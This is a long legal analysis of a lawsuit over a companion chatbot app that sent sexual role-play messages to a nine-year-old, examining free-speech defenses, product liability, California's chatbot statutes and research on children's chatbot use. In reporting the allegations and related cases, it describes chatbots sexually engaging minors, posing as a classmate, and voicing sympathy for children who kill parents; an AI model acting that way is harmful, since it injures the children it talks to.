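Google could raise Section 230 again once those records were available. The judge would then know whether the advertising system had the girl's age, whether it used her age to select her, and whether Google's software wrote any of the ad. If she was using her mother's ordinary account, Connelly would lose most of the argument that Google knew the user was a child, and would be left with the claim that Google should have looked harder at what Cloud Whale sent it. Section 230 protects companies most clearly against claims of that kind.

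## Whether a chatbot's words are a product or protected speech

Cloud Whale's own software wrote the messages to Connelly's daughter, so the company will probably rely less on Section 230 than on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. If a chatbot's output is part of how a product works, a sexual message to a child can be a defect, like a heater catching fire. If the output is speech, a judge may have to dismiss some claims even if the messages caused serious harm.

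A First Amendment defense can apply even though Connelly is a private citizen. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state uses its own power when its courts award damages for speech. The defense could therefore affect her negligence claim as well as her product liability claim.

### The argument that it is speech

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as defective products, as Tone (2026) argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. His first example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, reasoning that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, and that the threat of lawsuits would discourage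 people from sharing what they know. Another court rejected a mother's suit that blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a family's suit that blamed a suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games as it does books and films, and struck down a California law against selling violent games to children. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Cloud Whale could similarly describe PolyBuzz as interactive fiction, like a romance novel that the reader helps to write.

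The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that the companies being sued over chatbots have First Amendment rights of their own. In his view, the objection that a language model has no rights and no opinions to express is irrelevant, because the defendants are the companies, not the chatbots.

Users have rights too. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It was doubtful that the foreign governments that sent it had rights under the American constitution, but the people who wanted to read it did. By the same logic, an adult could have a right to read a chatbot's words even if the chatbot has no speech rights.

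Denying that chatbots produce speech would also presumably let a state forbid ChatGPT to criticize the state's governor, an example that Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, takes from her fellow law professor Eugene Volokh. That alarming result makes it hard to believe that everything a chatbot writes falls outside the First Amendment. But the law allows liability for some speech, including libel and fraud, so Cloud Whale would still have to show that the First Amendment protects these particular messages.

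### The argument that it is a product

Nobody at Cloud Whale chose the sentences that the girl read, as a novelist would have. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Megan Garcia's lawyers similarly argued, about Character.AI, that no human intention lies behind a chatbot's output. Cloud Whale's staff did choose how the app checks ages, which filters it applies and what happens when a user says she is a child. Those are ordinary engineering decisions, and product liability law is meant to make companies pay for bad ones.

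Tone thinks product liability law is appropriate for cars but not for words. A buyer can't inspect a car's accelerator, so the law holds the manufacturer liable for a faulty one, whereas a reader can weigh an idea and reject it. He cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man taunted another into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court ruled for the taunter because it presumed that an adult of sound mind could reject what he heard. That presumption is reasonable for adults who use chatbots, but a nine-year-old can't judge a sexual approach any better than she can inspect an accelerator.

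The judges in the mushroom case made an exception for aeronautical charts, which they accepted can be products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might be another example. A California appeal court had already treated such charts as products in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985). The exception fits the age check better than the messages, because an age check that admits a nine-year-old has failed to do its job, whereas a chatbot built for erotic role-play is working as intended when it produces such messages.

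The song case helps Cloud Whale less than it seems to. The California judges stressed that Osbourne had recorded his song years earlier for a general audience and had not interacted live with any particular listener. They contrasted it with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the state supreme court upheld a negligence verdict against a radio station. The station had run a live contest that sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey, and two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. A companion chatbot is more like the contest than the song, because it replies to one person within seconds, using what that person has just typed.

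### Sexual material for children

Even if Cloud Whale wins the argument that its chatbot produces speech, sexual messages to a young child are among the hardest kinds of speech to defend. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old boy, although adults could legally buy them. The video game ruling left that rule in place, and California lost that case partly because it had tried to extend the rule, which covers only sexual material, to violence. So the video game precedent that most helps Cloud Whale has an exception that closely fits Connelly's allegations.

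California makes it a crime to knowingly give minors sexual material that is harmful to them. The law covers suppliers who know a minor's age and those who fail to take reasonable care to find it out. Only prosecutors can enforce the law, and Connelly is not reported to be relying on it. But a California court can presume that a company was negligent if the company broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff.

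Cloud Whale could point out that the rule for minors doesn't cover every mention of sex or romance. A judge would have to consider whether the conversation as a whole was offensive by the standards for children and lacked serious value for them. A chat about a first kiss might be protected, but the messages reporters describe go much further. The company's better argument is that adults have a right to sexual fiction, and that the Supreme Court has refused to let the government limit adults to what is fit for children. If the company had to pay whenever a child got past its age gate, it might censor the app for everyone. That argument is much weaker once a user has typed that she is under 13.

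Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that an adult would be in prison for sending the messages a chatbot sent her son. This comparison explains why juries may have little patience with a free-speech defense, but it is incomplete as a legal argument. Such crimes usually require intent, and Connelly would have trouble proving that anyone at Cloud Whale meant to send sexual messages to a child.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

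The best-known ruling on these questions came in Garcia's own suit. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, then rated for ages 12 and up, in April 2023. He exchanged romantic and sexual messages with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, mainly one named after Daenerys Targaryen. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the Daenerys character.

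In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims survive motions to dismiss. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case.

Conway agreed with the company that it could defend its users' right to receive speech. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men it barred from buying beer. But she declined to rule, so early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate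 posts. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model.

For the product liability claims, Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content, but not to the extent that she complained of ideas or expressions in the chats. Garcia alleged that the chats had harmed Sewell, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

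She also declined to dismiss a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16, because neither side had properly argued whether the law covered the chats. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress.

The ruling postponed the question of whether the output was speech. Conway could have decided later, with more evidence, that it was, and she did not say how much protection sexual messages to a minor would get in that case. Garcia's lawyers called the ruling "truly historic", while FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory".

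#### How Google stayed in the case

Garcia argued that Google had made a component of Character.AI. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the language model LaMDA while working as engineers at Google, and she alleged that the model behind Character.AI also began there. Google later supplied the specialized computing power the app needed. In August 2024, it made a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders.

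She also argued that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. That claim required actual knowledge, and she cited Google's internal research on the dangers of models like LaMDA. Conway allowed both arguments to proceed. A Google spokesman, José Castañeda, strongly disagreed, saying Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to the Free Speech Center.

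Neither argument fits the PolyBuzz case as reporters have described it. Nobody has reported that Google helped build PolyBuzz, supplied its model or knew about the chats. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services, which Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs, from Twitter's ordinary service. The Supreme Court had found Twitter's service too general to count as knowing help for the terrorists who used it. YouTube advertising and Google Play are open to developers generally, so they look more like Twitter's service. The arguments could fit better if discovery showed that PolyBuzz runs on one of Google's models, but just renting computers to Cloud Whale probably wouldn't be enough.

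Connelly therefore needs her own theory, that Google advertised the app to a child and then delivered it. Character.AI was also in Google's store, but Conway did not rely on that. Google could claim free-speech protection for choosing which apps to carry, since *Moody* treats selecting other people's content as expression. Google would find it much harder to argue that failing to apply an age rating already displayed in its store was expression.

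#### The settlement

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reported that the court papers did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve. FIRE had supported an early appeal, but the case settled before any appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December the company said a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

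Conway's ruling does not bind a Los Angeles judge, who would apply California law on what counts as a product. But it gives Connelly's lawyers an example of how to sue over a companion chatbot without asking the court to punish ideas.

### Other rulings and pending cases

Two days before Conway's decision, a Georgia judge treated ChatGPT's output much more like ordinary publishing. A radio host had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. As Dobson Santiago recounts, Judge Tracie Cason applied the usual libel rules, including those from the First Amendment, and ruled for OpenAI. She did not have to decide whether the output was speech.

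A California court may issue a more useful ruling. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI to be handled together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. If the court decides whether a chatbot is a product, it would apply California law, but other trial judges wouldn't have to follow its decision.

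OpenAI also faces the free-speech question in Florida, where a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October. Her case concerns an adult who wanted information for a crime, so even a ruling for OpenAI might have little bearing on cases about sexual messages to children.

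The social media cases matter more in Los Angeles. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the product liability claims because the platforms were not products, but she held that the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claims. After a trial this year, Meta argued that *Moody* protected it. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that the court answered that *Moody* did not address harm from a platform's design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. If it does, Connelly could lose much of the support for her design claims.

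### Other children's cases

The Texas girl who allegedly encountered sexual content on Character.AI at nine was 11 when her family sued alongside the family of a 17-year-old boy, according to Tech Policy Press' *A.F. Et Al. v. Character Technologies, Et Al* (2024). Michigan Public reported that when the boy complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time, it expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The January settlements covered suits in Texas, probably including this one, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling that Connelly can use.

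A Virginia family made similar claims in December 2025 over a chatbot's sexual conversations with an 11-year-old. The family alleges that Character Technologies marketed its chatbot as safe for minors, according to Mealey's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025). In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

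Google faces the product-or-speech question more directly in the North Carolina couple's suit over their 13-year-old daughter, Emma. Her school had blocked the Gemini app, but she could still use the AI features in Google's search engine on her school laptop. Her parents say that she had no history of mental illness and that within months she was planning her suicide and funeral. In March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", and her parents intervened.

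Google said it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously, according to AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). It also says its AI search has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. One of the family's lawyers replied that Emma could keep going back "over and over and over again". Google can't blame another developer in that case because it built the AI itself, so it may have to argue there that a chatbot's answers are speech before it has to take a position on PolyBuzz's answers.

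### Attacking the design or the words

Connelly's complaint, as reporters describe it, challenges both the app's design and the chatbot's words. The design claims are that nothing effectively checked the girl's age and that the app carried on after she indicated she was under 13. The claims about words are that the character described sex with her and called her degrading names. Zaharoff mostly emphasizes design, telling reporters that the developer "failed to take even the most basic precautions", according to Barmann.

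The missing age check is the safest basis for the lawsuit. An age check treats all of PolyBuzz's stories alike and leaves adults free to read them, but it burdens adults who don't want to prove their age, which is why courts have disagreed over laws that require such checks. Even Bambauer, who thinks Conway was wrong about speech, accepts that claims over age checks can go ahead. Conway's ruling and Kuhl's reasoning on negligence both support these claims.

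The claim about the failure to react to the girl's stated age is nearly as safe from a free-speech defense, but the lawyers have to word it carefully. If they argue that the chatbot should have written something gentler, they are asking the court to regulate its words, whereas an argument that the company should have locked the account is about who may use the app.

Claims based on the messages themselves are riskier. The judge would have to decide whether the messages are speech, whether the rule on sexual material for minors covers them, and whether civil damages are a permissible penalty. The family could well win all three points, given the girl's age and how explicit the messages reportedly were. But Cloud Whale could appeal a loss on any of these points, and the claims over age checks may succeed without a ruling on them.

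Framing a suit as a design claim won't always work, however. A family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide, blaming the algorithm for recommending the series *13 Reasons Why*. The court dismissed the suit, observing that "without the content, there would be no claim." Cloud Whale will say the same, and in a sense it will be right, because nobody would sue over a chatbot that had spent days talking to a nine-year-old about harmless subjects. Connelly's lawyers can answer that content also matters when a shop sells pornography to a child, and the law can punish that sale without banning the magazine.

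Dobson Santiago sees a deeper difficulty, which is that the defect in a chatbot built to produce intimate messages is what it writes, while a lawnmower without a blade guard has a defect unrelated to communication. That is a good reason to be cautious about a claim that PolyBuzz's characters start sexual conversations by design. It applies much less to the age check, which Cloud Whale could improve without changing what its characters write to adults.

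The girl's lawyers can't keep the chatbot's words out of the trial entirely, because the jury has to know what she read to judge how badly it hurt her. The judge could admit the chat logs for that purpose and instruct jurors to hold the company liable only for letting a child into the conversation.

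## What California's chatbot law requires

Connelly's third claim rests on a California statute written for companion chatbots, so it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. The statute is narrower than its reputation suggests. It doesn't require companies to check anyone's age, and its clause on sexual material mostly covers images, while the messages that reporters describe were text.

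### Which law she is suing under

Barmann writes that the suit alleges a violation of California's chatbot law, "which was enacted this year." He almost certainly means SB 243, although his date is slightly wrong. The Governor of California (2025) announced its signing on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The parents suing Google over Gemini also rely on SB 243, which their lawyers at EdTech Law Center call the Companion Chatbot Law.

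California enacted another chatbot law this year, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 10. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, has the full text. The law is officially named Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. It can't help Connelly much because its main protections for children don't start until July 1, 2027. But it also deletes part of SB 243, and that deletion could hurt her case as early as next month.

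### Who has to comply, and with what

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across conversations. The law excludes customer service bots, office tools and simple voice assistants. Before Newsom signed it, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition might still cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that advocates also expected disputes over its vagueness.

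SB 243 clearly covers PolyBuzz. The law exempts a video game's chatbot only if it is limited to the game and can't discuss sexually explicit conduct, so PolyBuzz wouldn't qualify even if Cloud Whale compares the app to a video game when it argues about free speech.

An operator is anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state." The definition covers companies of any size, wherever they are based, so Cloud Whale seems to qualify.

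Every operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must also disclose, in the app or browser where people use the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

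Of the law's requirements, the disclosure about minors is the most relevant to Zaharoff's statement that the girl saw no warning or disclaimer, and it applies whatever the company knew about her age. The 17+ rating on Google Play probably doesn't satisfy it, because the rating appears on the store page rather than where she used the chatbot. Cloud Whale might point to its terms of service, which prohibit minors. SB 243 requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice elsewhere but doesn't use those words for this disclosure, so a line in the terms could conceivably be enough. If it isn't, Connelly faces the same causation problem as in her failure-to-warn claim.

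An operator has further duties to a user it "knows is a minor." It must tell the child that she is talking to AI. During continuing conversations, it must remind her at least every three hours that she should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct."

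The requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI could matter here because the character posed as a classmate. If Cloud Whale knew the girl's age and never told her that the classmate was software, it clearly broke the law. But PolyBuzz advertises "AI characters" and may well display such a notice in every chat. The break reminder matters only if she chatted for three hours without a break, and no report suggests she did.

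### Whether Cloud Whale knew her age

SB 243 doesn't define "knows." Unless Connelly's daughter entered her real birth date, Connelly has to rely on what the girl typed in the chat to show knowledge.

The girl's lawyers can argue that a company knows what its users tell it. She made her statement to the service itself, and Cloud Whale's software used that message to generate a reply. If a company counted as knowing only what an employee had read, it could avoid every duty to children by not reading chats.

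Cloud Whale can argue that storing a statement is different from knowing it is true, especially in role-play. The legislature also could have covered companies that *should* have known, but it didn't. A separate California law on age signals from app stores expressly treats a developer that receives a signal as having actual knowledge, and SB 243 has no similar provision for chats.

A later attempt to amend SB 243 doesn't settle whether the law requires an operator to know that a user is a minor. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the law, tried to amend it this year with SB 300, under which its duties would apply when an operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis, called this a change to the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) called it a clarification,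 which would mean that SB 243 already required actual knowledge. The official summary on GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) refers instead to "constructive knowledge," which usually covers what a company should have known. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill because it believed the bill set that looser standard. SB 300 never passed, and a judge would be wise to disregard these conflicting accounts.

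The most useful evidence would be a record of how Cloud Whale's software handled the message. If a program flagged the girl as a likely child and the chat continued, the company knew she was a child in any sensible meaning of the word "knew". If nothing flagged her, a judge could reasonably let a jury decide whether the company knew. Even if it did, the extra duties would apply only from the moment she gave her age.

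### Whether the clause on sexual material covers text

This is the weakest part of Connelly's claim under SB 243, because no report mentions sexual images. Her lawyers could argue that words on a screen are visual, but then "visual" would exclude almost nothing in a chat app.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 300's proposal to replace "visual" with "facilitating the exchange of" "broadens the scope of the provision significantly," which implies a narrow reading of the present law. On the same day, however, the committee's analysis of the other bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), summarized SB 243 as requiring operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material," with no mention of images. Connelly's lawyers can quote that summary, but the judge has to apply the statute rather than the committee's description of it.

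The plaintiffs have a better chance with the second half of the clause, about telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, because a chatbot can do that in writing. SB 243 borrows its definition of such conduct from the federal law on child sexual abuse images. The definition covers actual and simulated sexual acts but not kissing. A message urging the girl to perform one of the covered acts would fit the clause well.

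Much of the role-play may not have directly stated that a child should engage in sexual conduct. In Barmann's account, a character described sexual acts with her, and Cloud Whale can argue that describing an act is different from saying a child should engage in it. The word "directly" supports the company, since it seems to exclude hints and implications. Connelly can reply that a role-play invites the user to act her part, so each message in effect tells her what to do next. Her lawyers could add that taking part in such a scene is itself "simulated" conduct, though the federal definition was designed for pictures of people acting out a scene for a camera.

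The exact wording of the logs will therefore matter, because one message telling the girl to do something sexual in real life would be much better evidence than many in which the character narrates.

Even if such a message exists, Cloud Whale can still argue that Pure Mode was a reasonable measure that failed, because the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect results. That defense would be plausible if Pure Mode was on and let through an unusual message. It would be much less plausible if the company knew her age and left her in the adult version, or if the setting failed for days.

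A law about children and companion chatbots that leaves out most written sexual role-play has an obvious gap. Senator Padilla said in a January statement that California "must continue to strengthen protections" against AI exposing minors to sexually explicit material. Trade groups opposing SB 300 told the legislature there were "no clear gaps" for the bill to fill. Their assertion will be hard to believe if Cloud Whale defeats this part of the claim because the messages were only text.

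### Whether Google is an operator

If Connelly is also bringing this claim against Google, she can argue that an app store makes an app available to people in California, in the ordinary sense of the words. The definition of an operator doesn't require the company to have built the chatbot. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm that advises businesses, reads "operator" as including any entity that deploys a covered chatbot.

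But "deploys" fits a business that puts another company's chatbot on its own website better than it fits an app store. Most of the duties also make no sense for a store. An operator has to interrupt long conversations, respond when a user mentions suicide and, from 2027, count how often it refers people to a crisis service. Google can't do any of this for chats inside PolyBuzz because it doesn't see them. Under SB 243, an operator also has a duty to control "its companion chatbot," and PolyBuzz's chatbot is not Google's.

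Connelly could answer that Google can at least show the warning about minors on the store page. Google could do this, but a judge who required it would have to treat the store as an operator for that one duty and overlook the other duties. Google would probably win this argument. It has a much weaker argument in the case over Gemini, its own chatbot.

### The dates of the chats and a repeal in January

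California courts presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier conduct, so Connelly almost certainly has no claim under SB 243 if all the chats took place in 2025. Her lawyers have the logs, which are presumably dated, so it would be odd for them to cite this law if every message came before it took effect. They might have cited it anyway, hoping that some continuing failure, such as a missing disclosure, lasted into 2026, but she would still need an injury caused by that failure.

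SB 1119 rewrites the section of SB 243 that contains the duties to known minors, and the new version omits those duties. GovBuddy notes that California laws usually take effect on the January 1 after they are signed unless they set another date, and SB 1119 sets none for this deletion. So the duties that best fit Connelly's case apparently end on January 1, 2027, less than a month after she sued.

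That may hurt her case even though the chats came earlier. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court restated an old rule that when the legislature repeals a statute, pending suits based only on that statute end unless the legislature saves them or the plaintiff already has a final judgment. SB 1119 has no express saving clause for suits like hers. It preserves duties "imposed under any other law," but Cloud Whale could argue that no law imposes a duty once it has been deleted.

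Connelly can answer that the legislature was replacing these duties with stricter ones and can't have meant to excuse what companies did in 2026. Courts sometimes treat a repeal as a continuation of the old law when the legislature re-enacts much the same rule at the same time. But the new rules are quite different from the old ones, and most start six months later, so the repeal looks like a real danger to the claim under SB 243. It wouldn't affect negligence or product liability, which don't depend on that law. The disclosure about minors also stays in force, along with the right to sue over it.

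### What she could recover

SB 243 lets anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue for a court order, damages, and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. According to National Law Review, California was the first state to combine specific safety rules for companion chatbots with a private right to sue. Recovering fees could help Connelly because people who win ordinary negligence suits in California usually pay their own lawyers.

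The damages are the greater of her daughter's actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and the amount depends heavily on the method.

Suppose, using numbers invented for this example, that Cloud Whale broke three duties to the girl, that the chats went on for five days after it knew her age, and that 200 messages fell within the clause on sexual material. If each broken duty is one violation, the minimum is 3 × $1,000, or $3,000. If each duty is broken again every day, there are 15 violations and the minimum is $15,000. If each of the 200 messages is a violation, the minimum for the messages alone is $200,000.

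Suppose a jury values the girl's distress at $100,000. She would receive the larger of that amount and the minimum, not both. Her award would be $100,000 under either of the first two methods and $200,000 under the third. The $1,000 minimum per violation therefore increases her award only if a court finds more than 100 violations.

Courts seem unlikely to count each message as a separate violation of the clause on sexual material, because the clause requires a company to institute reasonable measures. A company without them has failed once, or perhaps once for each child, however many messages follow. Connelly's lawyers can point out that the legislature wrote "per violation" rather than "per user," and that a flat $1,000 would hardly deter a company with millions of users. The minimum is probably most useful to people whose injuries are hard to value. This girl's therapy bills and evidence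 of serious distress should support damages well above it.

### What critics said, and the stricter bills

No court seems to have interpreted SB 243 yet, and there are no reports of a company paying damages under it. In July the trade groups TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the legislature that the law "has not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced." Connelly's case or the Gemini case could produce the first ruling on the law.

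Child-safety groups disliked the law from the start. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" that lawmakers had watered down under industry pressure, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Tom Pickett, chief executive of Headspace, which has its own mental health chatbot, told Axios that the law struck a "reasonable balance." Steyer's description is close to accurate when applied to Connelly's allegations.

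Steyer's group had preferred a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit interactions with a child. It would have let the attorney general seek $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. The ban would have fitted the PolyBuzz allegations far better, because it wasn't limited to images or to telling a child what to do.

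Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared that such broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on minors using these products. That worry is reasonable for a homework helper, since nobody can guarantee what a language model will write, but it is a weak objection to restricting an app that already bans minors and sells sexual role-play to adults.

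Padilla's narrower bill, SB 300, would have extended SB 243's clause to written sexual material and made operators responsible for preventing it, whatever measures they had taken. The trade groups objected, fairly, that one bad message could then make a careful company liable. The Assembly committee replied in its analysis that this, if true, "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors." The Senate had passed the bill 38–0, but it stalled in the Assembly on August 30.

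Lawmakers focused mainly on SB 1119 and a twin Assembly bill, AB 2023. Common Sense Media supported both in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026). AB 2023 stalled on the same day as SB 300, at Padilla's own request, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026), but SB 1119 became law. Among other things, it will require companies that let children use their chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent obscene exchanges with them and to keep a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child." Children will be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours a day.

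The legislature softened SB 1119 before passing it. Earlier versions would have let children seek punitive damages, according to successive summaries on CalMatters (2026). The final law allows actual damages, requires serious distress if the harm is emotional, and has no $1,000 minimum. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

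The new law may do little for the next child who gets into an app like PolyBuzz. Children can sue only over the protections that apply when an operator "permits a child user to access a companion chatbot," and Cloud Whale prohibits minors. A child's lawyers would have to argue that a company permits children to use its chatbot if it fails to keep them out, and Cloud Whale would cite its ban in response. A company that bans children will still have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, but only prosecutors can enforce that duty.

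## What is known about sexual chatbots and harm to children

Each of Connelly's claims requires her to prove that the chats injured her daughter, but the research is of limited help. Many children under 13 use chatbots, but nobody has counted how many use apps like PolyBuzz. Adults posing as children have received sexual messages from several companion apps, but no published study seems to have measured how such messages affect children.

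### How many children use companion apps

The best-known survey of companion chatbot use, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), left out children under 13. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. About 72% had used an AI companion, but only 8% used one for romance or flirting.

The survey defined AI companions broadly. According to a presentation by Robb, it described them to teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and said it was not about tools that just answer questions. ChatGPT still counted if a teenager used it as a companion, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Later that year, Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages and found that 64% used chatbots of any kind. It would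 be strange if more teenagers used companions than used chatbots at all, so the wording of the questions probably makes a large difference.

Surveys in 2026 included younger children. One conducted for Common Sense Media in March covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude, or Copilot". The group's other survey this year covered 1,211 children of the same ages. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) puts that survey's figure for nine-year-olds at 36%. The second survey seems to have covered use in free time. That may explain its lower total for ages 9 to 12, since many children that age use AI on school computers.

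The 36% is a rough figure. If the sample was spread evenly over the nine ages, it included about 135 nine-year-olds, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 28% to 44%.

The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or comfort.

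None of these results is specific to companion app use by children under 13. One Common Sense survey gave only general chatbots as examples, and the other grouped chatbots with companions. A nine-year-old who asked Gemini about volcanoes could therefore be counted the same way as one who spent a week in a role-play with a companion app.

Still, Connelly can cite the surveys to support the argument that children's use of PolyBuzz was foreseeable. In them, 36% of nine-year-olds had tried some kind of chatbot, and 66% of children aged 9 to 12 named YouTube as the one platform they couldn't live without.

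### What the apps write to children

Common Sense Media asked young chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Among users aged 9 to 12, 16% said yes, or about 9% of all children that age. The question would also cover violence or swearing, and a child might not recognize a sexual message as wrong, so the share who encountered sexual content could be lower or higher.

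Across all ages, 33% of the children who had such an experience told a trusted adult about the latest one, and 53% did not. If the companies ask why Connelly's daughter didn't complain, her lawyers can cite these figures.

Adults can also study exposure by posing as children. For a thesis in Geneva, Samia Firmino looked at more than 100 AI companions over a year and analyzed 11 in depth. She described the results in a UNICEF interview (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*). When she told the apps she was a child, most gave worrying replies, and some immediately became sexually explicit. One chatbot wrote that this was illegal but continued. Only one had good safeguards. It asked her age, changed its replies and urged her to report harmful behavior.

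Only one companion app responded safely when a user said she was a child. That may be the most useful result for Connelly, because her lawyers need to show that a safe response is possible. But the interview doesn't include the number of conversations, so a jury couldn't learn from it how often the other apps failed.

In 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a report on Character.AI called *Darling Please Come Back Soon*. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children to talk to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation, which is about one every ten minutes. The groups campaign against such products and used their own definition of harm. The rate also covers only 50 characters on one app, and most of the app's users never talked to most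 of those characters.

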